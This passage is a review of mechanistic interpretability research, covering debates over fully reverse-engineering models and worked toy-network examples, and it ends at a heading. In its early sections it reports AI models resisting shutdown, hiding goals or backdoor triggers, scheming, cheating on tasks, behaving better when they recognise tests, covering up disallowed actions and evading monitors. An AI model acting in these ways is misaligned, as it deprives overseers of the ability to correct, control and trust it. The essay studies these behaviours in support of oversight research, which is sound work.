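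A fair test of this kind requires researchers to commit to a prediction before they run the model, on inputs unlike those that suggested the explanation. The Gemini researchers didn't analyze neurons or circuits, so prediction doesn't always require the two achievements described earlier. Their result also didn't hold for every model. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

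A model whose behavior we can predict accurately may still fail on rare inputs. If it behaves as predicted on a million randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that it departs from the prediction on fewer than about 3 inputs in a million. Over a billion requests, that could still mean up to about 3,000 unpredicted responses. A model with a hidden trigger, such as a particular date or phrase, might behave perfectly on every input that lacks it.

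Showing that a model has no hidden goal means making a claim about all of its parts and all of its possible inputs. The nearest thing to a test is to train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can find it. Marks and colleagues did this. Google DeepMind's team admires the experiment but notes that the researchers also received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Even finding every planted goal would show only that researchers can find goals like those, and a goal that arose by itself during training might look quite different.

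Finding a harmful mechanism is much easier than ruling one out, because a single good example is enough. Nanda, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

### Source code and lists of features

In a 2021 passage that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues set out the original ambition of recovering something like a transformer's source code. Developers and users were still discovering what models could do, sometimes unhappily, years after training. Readable source code might help people explain known safety problems, find others, and perhaps even anticipate problems in powerful models not yet built.

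Source code would give a faithful account of any behaviour a researcher looked up, but it wouldn't by itself show that a model was safe. Programmers regularly miss security flaws in ordinary software even when they have all of its source code.

Olah hoped for something closer to a guarantee. If researchers could search a list of all a model's features for anything resembling deception, their conclusion would also apply to untested inputs.

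This would work only if the list of features were complete, every description held on unusual inputs, and harmless features stayed harmless in combination. The last condition may be the hardest to check, because the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet form about 578 trillion pairs.

### Gao's defence of complete understanding

Gao still wants to understand neural networks fully, partly because researchers often can't tell from a model's behaviour which hypothesis is right, especially if the model might be scheming. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program with print statements, each of which reveals a little and may mislead. A programmer who switches to a debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

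His other reason is that future AI systems will probably differ from current ones, so a safety method that works now may stop working. Knowing why the method works gives people some idea of when that will happen, and without that knowledge they may get no warning.

A supporter in the comments adds that if developers use an internal signal to detect bad behaviour and then train the model against that signal, they encourage the model to hide it. A deeper explanation might let them correct the cause of the behaviour instead, and might be harder for a model to evade. Nobody has shown this for a large model, but the two programmes do differ here, because a simple detector can stop working without developers noticing.

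Gao defends the field but admits that full understanding has no watertight definition. He thinks researchers can still measure progress towards it by testing how well a model performs when its parts follow their descriptions and how well a circuit survives causal scrubbing. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest versions of these measures, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao sees an incentive problem, since a paper that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than an older paper that met a lenient one.

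He proposes starting with small models, including ones trained to have very few connections, and working up to a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1. Patterns that recur there might make GPT-2 easier to interpret, and so on for larger models. This would help with large models only if they reuse those patterns.

Another commenter considers the goal unattainable because the world is very detailed, a model inherits much of that detail, and no person can hold all of it in mind. Gao could reply that a person need only be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But the commenter points out that being certain of the answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again means understanding the whole model. Settling for answers that are merely much more reliable than those from other methods would avoid the problem, though the commenter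 doubts that such a goal still deserves to be called ambitious.

Sharkey and colleagues also defend reverse engineering, but for a different reason. Researchers who search a model for human concepts can find only the concepts they thought of, and the model may use others. A model 1% the size of GPT-3 already predicts the next token better than people do, so it probably doesn't work the way people do.

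They divide reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, describing the parts, and checking the descriptions, and they find open problems at every step. They think neurons, heads and layers are not natural units, and the methods for finding better ones lack solid theoretical foundations. A description has to cover both what activates a part and how the part affects later layers. For checking descriptions, they discuss shared benchmarks and models designed to have a known mechanism. They judge that the field has "considerable distance to cover" before it meets most of its goals, which include predicting how models will act in new situations and when they will acquire new abilities.

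### Google DeepMind's change of goal

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had also been aiming for complete reverse engineering, but in a December 2025 post it announced that it had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't involve the model's internals.

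In the post's main example, which comes from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

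They achieved this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. Nanda and colleagues themselves point out a possible flaw in the result. The vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour that it seemed to reveal. They don't think this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing more about what the vector does.

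They made the change partly because ambitious work, including their own, had achieved less than they expected. Most existing techniques also struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, in which large models reason at length and act in complicated environments. They also saw an opportunity, since models now do things worth investigating, such as scheming and cheating on tasks, that earlier models didn't do.

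They describe near-complete reverse engineering as "far out of reach" and list several obstacles. Features may be in superposition across layers as well as within them. Models now generate tokens partly at random, hold long conversations and use outside tools, so one behaviour can involve a great many separate computations. SAEs and similar methods leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Networks also repair themselves when researchers switch off one part, because other parts may compensate, and the experiment then understates what the missing part normally does. Models designed to be interpretable avoid some of these problems but cost too much to train at the largest sizes.

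Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Past successes came from studying the clear structure, and Nanda and colleagues are willing to leave the tail unexplained. This is reasonable if the goal is to explain why a model did a particular thing, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a model contains nothing harmful, because a harmful mechanism could be in the tail.

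Nanda and colleagues disagree with Gao most sharply about how to measure progress. They want to judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability methods then have to compete with methods that take fewer resources and never look inside a model, so research survives by winning that comparison, whether or not it produces understanding. Nanda and colleagues point out that a task can itself test understanding, as finding a model's hidden goal does. This answers part of the objection but doesn't help research whose practical use nobody can yet foresee. A commenter on their post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have passed a test of practical results.

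The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but its members disagree about how many. It argues only that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good by taking the pragmatic approach. The team concedes that it is hard to tell whether too many people work on reverse engineering. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it.

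### Anthropic's change of goal

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team had mainly focused on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

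Lindsey first argues that safety work needs interpretability now. Models have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, but its written reasoning may not show this, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

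In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a more limited goal than full decomposition. According to Longterm Wiki, the company aims to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of the models.

It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met this target, because the number of undetected problems will be unknown. Researchers can plant problems in a model and measure what share a method detects, but they would have to assume that natural problems are no harder to find. A method that missed one problem in ten would arguably still meet the target.

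### Impossible or too slow

People may give up on complete understanding because they think it is impossible, or only because they think it can't be done in time. Nanda has given both reasons. In a 2025 interview, quoted in a forum post titled *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model's messy internals to give robust guarantees. Robert Wiblin's summary, in his introduction to the interview, was that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

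In the December post, Nanda and colleagues are more cautious about calling complete understanding impossible, and write that they can't rule out success with more time and investment. They want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they especially value work that would help if very advanced AI arrives in two to five years. But they would want quick feedback even if it were 20 years away, because they think research without feedback tends to go wrong. They now think their strongest argument is that the new approach seems to do more good, which could be true even if complete understanding were possible.

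Lindsey's opening reasons and Amodei's reason concern urgency and don't imply that full decomposition is impossible. Gao accepts that it "might not even be possible" but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. Sharkey and colleagues treat the obstacles as open research problems. The commenter who said that no person can hold all of a model's detail argues from impossibility, as do Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in their case against the whole programme.

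If the problem is lack of time, AI systems can now help by doing much of the work. Google DeepMind's team already has agents carry out some kinds of investigation. Cammarata wants to run experiments on neurons "at agentic scale", and says his retrained image classifier is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. If most neurons in large language models are as readable as he believes, superposition, one of the obstacles Google DeepMind lists, becomes less serious. Self-repair and the length of modern models' computations would remain obstacles.

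Extra labour doesn't let a person hold more detail, but people could leave the detail to another AI system. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training one model on a large collection of experiments on another, so that it can answer questions such as whether the second model has an objective it wouldn't disclose. The first model would have to turn each question into something testable and produce data that meets the test, both in a way that people have good reason to trust. Overseers might then get their answer without anyone understanding how the second model works.

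## Small networks that have been reverse-engineered

Researchers who hope to understand a network completely usually begin with one small enough to test on every possible input. The best-known example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to compute a + b mod 113, the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it saw 30% of the 12,769 possible inputs in training. It soon memorised those, but took about 10,000 passes through the training data before it could answer the rest. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

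### Addition on a circle

The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. It turns a number a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The attention and MLP layers then combine the pairs for a and b, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

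Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

which is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise.

The calculation is easy to do by hand for 3 + 4 mod 5, with k = 1. Consecutive numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 3 is at 216 degrees, or (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 is at 288 degrees, or (0.31, −0.95). The identities give (−0.81, 0.59) for the sum, which is the point at 144 degrees that represents 2. The scores for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so 2 has the highest score.

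With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1 to separate them reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the next-highest answer about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account and found that the matrix that turns neuron outputs into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. A sum of the five cosine terms accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. The ablations are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced its loss by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' outputs halved the loss, and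 removing only those ten made the network do worse than random guessing.

This explanation is in terms of directions, but most individual neurons also have a simple structure. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Someone who examined the neurons one at a time could therefore sort most of them by frequency, and would find 44 for k = 14. But they would need to take a weighted sum over many neurons to find cos(w(a + b)).

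The account also helps explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each stage of training if it could use only the five frequencies. Its performance under this restriction began to improve after about 1,400 passes, long before the full network could answer questions it had not been trained on. The later jump in accuracy on those questions came as training removed the memorised answers.

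### Other ways to add

Similar networks can learn a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method above the Clock. It has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which attention can do. When the researchers fixed the attention to always weight a and b equally, the network instead learned what they call the Pizza algorithm.

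The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. In the mod 5 example, three pairs add up to 2. The midpoint of 3 and 4 is at 252 degrees, 0.81 from the centre of the circle. The midpoints of 0 and 2 and of 1 and 1 are both at 72 degrees, 0.31 and 1 from the centre. The two angles are opposite directions, so all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line. Doubling a midpoint's angle identifies its line, because twice 72 is 144, and twice 252 is 504, which is also 144 after a full turn.

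The resulting score has an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

A Pizza network should therefore be less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle, and Zhong and colleagues found that it was. When they restricted the network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. If a and b are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is so close to the centre that its direction is hard to read. Accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three. The full network corrected the remaining errors with additional circles that work best for the pairs the others get wrong.

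The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how constrained its attention was, and some networks may have combined the two algorithms. Many networks fitted neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular representations. Zhong and colleagues left the others for future study.

Some of the variety may be superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers given as pictures.

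A network can also seem to have no simple explanation because researchers are using the wrong axes. Networks that learned to multiply mod p seemed to use every frequency at once, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reordered the numbers as successive powers of a single number. Mod 5, for example, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat. To multiply 3 by 4, one can write them as 2³ and 2² and add the exponents. This gives 2⁵, which is 2 mod 5, as is 12. With the numbers in this order, the networks used only a few frequencies, and their neurons sorted cleanly by frequency. The networks were multiplying by adding exponents on a circle.

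### Two explanations of one kind of network

Two groups of researchers reached different conclusions about networks of the same design trained on the same task. Given any two of the 120 ways to rearrange five items, the networks have to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the addition algorithm to the shuffle network. One can assign a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. They concluded that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes c and adding up the diagonal. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)). Two sets of such matrices accounted for about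 85% of the variation in the shuffle network's scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. In their account, most neurons check where individual items go. For example, one neuron helps check whether the two shuffles together move the item in place 5 to place 1. If the first shuffle moves it to place 2, that adds −2 to the neuron's input. The second shuffle adds 2 if it moves the item in place 2 to place 1, and some other number if it doesn't. The total is zero if the item ends up in place 1 and nonzero otherwise, so a nonzero total rules out every answer that moves the item in place 5 to place 1. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and ending places, identify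 the answer.

ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the network needs additional neurons with the signs reversed. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would do better if they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which preserves the size of negative totals. Accuracy remained perfect, and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻¹², an improvement that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

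Both groups could inspect every weight and test all 14,400 inputs, and both supported their accounts with ablations. They still disagreed about the algorithm.

### Turning explanations into proofs

Researchers can compare explanations of a network by using them to prove how accurate it is. Running a small network on every input proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this takes a long time. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reasoned that a good explanation should make a shorter proof possible. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to allow for the worst case. Researchers can then judge an explanation by the length of the proof and by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the real one.

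"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" uses explanations of how a network works to prove a minimum accuracy for it. The paper tests this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. The networks' average accuracy is 99.92%, but measuring this by running all 16.8 million possible inputs takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations. A proof that uses only the fact that the network divides into separate paths takes about 34 million operations and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. A proof that also uses how attention depends on a number's size takes about 2 million, but guarantees only 70.2%. Among proofs of about the same length, the guaranteed accuracy tended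 to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

The main obstacle was small, patternless errors. Like interference between features in superposition, these errors mostly cancel out if their signs are random, but researchers writing a proof must assume that the errors all add up unless they can show otherwise. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, their worst-case estimate of the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. Their network had only one layer, and errors can build up more in a deeper one.

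The explanation of modular addition was incomplete by the same standard. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues described what enters and leaves the MLP layer, but not how the layer turns its input into its output. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the layer doubles angles, but only by running every input.

Yip and colleagues explained the doubling in a Pizza network. Each neuron has its own angle φ, which shifts the wave it receives, and it affects the scores through a wave shifted by 2φ. The neurons' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral from −π to π:

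∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

This is like estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with one neuron per rectangle. Yip and colleagues used the formula to bound the layer's error without running every input. Studying one neuron at a time would not reveal the algorithm, because a single rectangle gives little idea of the total area.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to examine the dispute about shuffles. They concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. They proposed a more complete account that implies both groups' observations, and tested it on 100 newly trained networks. For 45 of them, proofs based on this account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in about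 a third of the time needed to run every input. For about half, the proofs guaranteed nothing, and many of these networks turned out not to work the way the account describes. Proofs based on Stander and colleagues' account guaranteed nothing for any network.

A proof can fail even when the explanation is right, because it may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew could not work as Stander and colleagues describe, and the results again supported that description. A mistaken explanation can therefore pass a reasonable set of interventions, which is a serious problem for research on larger models, where interventions are usually the best evidence available.

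### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues (2022) studied a behaviour of a real language model, GPT-2 small, rather than a toy task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that information to steer attention away from "John", and a final group copies the remaining name.

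This result was a landmark because nobody had trained the model for the task, but the explanation is much less complete than the one for modular addition. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that each head consists of 64 channels and that the circuit does not explain the MLP layers. When Wang and colleagues switched off the heads that copy the name, other heads took over. Google DeepMind's team lists this kind of self-repair among the obstacles to reverse engineering. Some heads also pushed the output away from the correct answer.

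Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) later showed that the measured faithfulness of circuits like this one depends on details of the ablation, such as what replaces the removed parts. A high score is hard to interpret if another reasonable choice would have given a different score.

### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can train a network to be easier to reverse-engineer than an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

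Rotating the residual stream would make most of the zeros nonzero, so a rotated copy would break the rule. The stream's individual coordinates, which are arbitrary in an ordinary transformer's architecture, are therefore natural units here.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network fixed at its average values over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit for a task severely harmed performance on that task.

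One circuit, with 12 parts and 9 connections, determines whether a string in the code ends with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which is above it, but two in 20 tokens give 0.1, which is below. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it close a simple list with two brackets by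 putting extra opening brackets in a comment. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. These predictions are better evidence for this explanation than the circuit's small size, because they concern inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

However, Gao and colleagues fully examined only three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took about a day's work. Some parts of these circuits had one clear meaning on the task but other meanings elsewhere in the training data. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt they could have traced it without knowing the task in advance. Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

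A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the model easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits interpretable. GPT-3, by comparison, has 175 billion weights. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

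Researchers have also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In one study, they trained a sparse model alongside a small ordinary model, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other type. A second experiment had a weaker effect. The results suggest that the two models represent some things in corresponding ways, but two examples in a four-layer model are not enough to show that one explains the other.

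*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. If this is correct, researchers may be able to explain parts of a sparse model without first choosing a task. But one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

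### Why success may not carry over

The addition network shows that ordinary training can produce an algorithm that people can discover, write down in a few lines and test on every input. Nanda and colleagues did not need to build the network in a special way to find the algorithm. The network is therefore a counterexample to the claim that neural networks are incomprehensible by nature.

But researchers had advantages here that they lack with large models. Stander and colleagues note that they could test every input, that their network was small, and that mathematicians had already studied the task thoroughly. Even so, they found the work difficult and the answer surprising. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are only ten tokens long. Researchers also have no mathematical theory of giving medical advice or writing a persuasive letter that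 they could use to work out what kind of algorithm to look for.

Each of the small networks also performs only one task. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work. Explaining one circuit in a large model would also require explaining how it interacts with the others.

Gao's plan to work up from small interpretable models to larger ones depends on the small and large models sharing mechanisms. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea. In the strong version, networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. In the weak version, they follow common principles but differ in the details. The paper's evidence supported only the weak version, because networks that differed only in their random starting weights used different sets of matrices. If the weak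 version holds, researchers who know the general algorithm would know what to look for in a new network, but would still have to examine it to find out what it had learned.

Gao and colleagues hope to extend the series of interpretable models to one as capable as GPT-3, but they also consider that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, better methods could produce a correct circuit that is still too large for anyone to understand.

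## Attempts to explain computations in large language models

Until 2023, researchers had traced circuits mostly in toy networks and in language models about the size of GPT-2 small. In July 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, in which they tried the same methods on Chinchilla. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small.

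### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues studied only how Chinchilla gets from the text of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question to the letter beside it. For example, if Paris is correct and is listed as option B, the model has to output "B". They did not study how Chinchilla determines that Paris is correct.

The methods for locating the important parts worked well on a model the size of Chinchilla. About 45 of its 5,200 parts (5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers) accounted for most of the direct effect on the answer. The most interesting were a few heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it.

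Explaining how those heads find the correct letter was harder. Each head compares vectors of 128 dimensions, which the researchers could compress to a few dimensions without loss on ordinary questions. These dimensions seemed to track a letter's place in the list, such as "second item". If the heads used nothing else, it should not matter whether the second option is labeled B or Q. But when the researchers used random letters as labels, their explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did.

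According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, other researchers have also found that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that feel arbitrary. A circuit found using the labels A to D may therefore be only one of several that the model uses to answer multiple-choice questions.

### The failed attempt to explain fact lookup

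In December 2023, Neel Nanda and three colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a clearer failure in *Fact Finding*. They tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B, a mid-sized open model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model continues with "basketball". Neither name alone implies basketball, so the model has to combine the two.

The researchers studied how a language model recalls an athlete's sport, using about 1,500 athletes from three sports. They narrowed the lookup down to a few early MLP layers with roughly 50,000 neurons in total. After those layers, a linear probe could read the sport from the vector at the name's last token, and later attention heads carried it to the end of the prompt. But the researchers could not explain how the neurons turn a name into a sport. Their evidence went against the simplest account, in which each neuron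 recognises a combination of name tokens and adds the matching facts in a single step.

Nanda and his colleagues suspected that there may be little to find in how the model looks up athletes' sports. A network that adds numbers can use the same few sines and cosines for every pair, but no rule connects athletes' names to their sports. Choosing among three sports takes at most about 1.6 bits per athlete, or about 2,400 bits for 1,500 athletes. Any explanation that reproduces all the lookups must contain roughly that much arbitrary detail, however the network stores it. They suggested treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying what the rest of the model does with the entries.

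Shone and Dunlap list this 2023 study among the observations that led researchers to give up on interpreting neurons. They found that the neurons behind a fact mostly represent related concepts, which makes the study's result less discouraging, because a fact spread over many neurons can still be interpretable. But they interpret neurons mainly by what the neurons add to the residual stream. The 2023 team wanted to know why certain neurons fire for Michael Jordan and not for another Michael, which is a question about the neurons' inputs. Shone and Dunlap's examples also come from a newer model with gated neurons.

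Finding where a model stores a fact doesn't establish how the model works. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have changed a fact stored in a model by editing one part of it, despite strong evidence that the fact was in another part.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, in which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described a method for tracing how a model gets from a particular prompt to its next token. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

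The first step is to build a replacement model with more readable units. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to predict the outputs of the MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a₁ lists the activations of the features that read at layer 1, a₂ those that read at layer 2, and so on, the predicted output of MLP layer ℓ is

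ŷ_ℓ = W₁,ℓ a₁ + W₂,ℓ a₂ + … + W_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ

A single transcoder feature can do in one step what might otherwise take a chain of near-identical features in successive layers. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder's predictions of the MLP layers' outputs in place of those layers. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

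The second step corrects the replacement for the prompt under study. The researchers run the original model, record where each attention head attends and how much normalisation rescales each vector, and fix both at those values in the replacement. At every layer and token, they also add the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one as an error term. These error terms guarantee that the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, even if the features are useless, so the match is not evidence for the explanation.

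The third step is to draw the graph. With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Each contribution is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" has an input of 5, with 2 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a feature that promotes capitals in general, 0.5 directly from "Dallas" and 1 from error terms. A fifth of the input comes from the error terms, which nobody can label or trace further back.

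A full graph is too large to read, so the fourth step is pruning. The method converts each contribution into a share of its target's input and multiplies the shares along every path to the output. In the example, "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to the "Austin" feature. If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", its influence on "Austin" through "Texas" is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. "Dallas" also supplies 10% directly, so its total influence is 34%. If A is the matrix of all such shares, the sum over all paths is A + A² + A³ + …. The method then removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues could typically remove about nine tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then grouped similar features by hand.

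The pruned graph for Dallas had a two-step route, from "Dallas" to "Texas", then from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also had a weaker direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine reasoning with a memorised association.

The graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the original, so the last step is to intervene in the original model. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and added "California" features from another prompt, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a step in finding the capital, but much weaker evidence about the many small contributions that the pruning removed.

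### What the graphs leave out

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. That figure is a share of the prompts, so it doesn't mean that anyone has explained a quarter of the model. The published examples are successes, and even in those, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

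According to Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. A modern model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

The method's biggest omission is that it doesn't explain attention patterns. It fixes where each head attends, so a graph can show that information about Texas moved from one token to another but not why the head attended there. For some tasks, that is the main thing to explain. In Chinchilla's multiple-choice circuit, for example, the hard part was explaining why the heads attend to the correct letter, which an attribution graph would not show.

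A later Anthropic paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), addresses part of the problem. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on a product of the two tokens' vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the product is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. Researchers can then see, for example, that a head attends from one token to another because a "needs a name" feature on the first matches an "is a name" feature on the second. But if each token has 50 active features, there are 2,500 pairs for a single head and a single pair of tokens.

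The graphs also leave out inactive features. If a model answers a question because a feature for "I don't know this person" stayed off, the graph won't show that reason.

### Tracing with neurons and with agents

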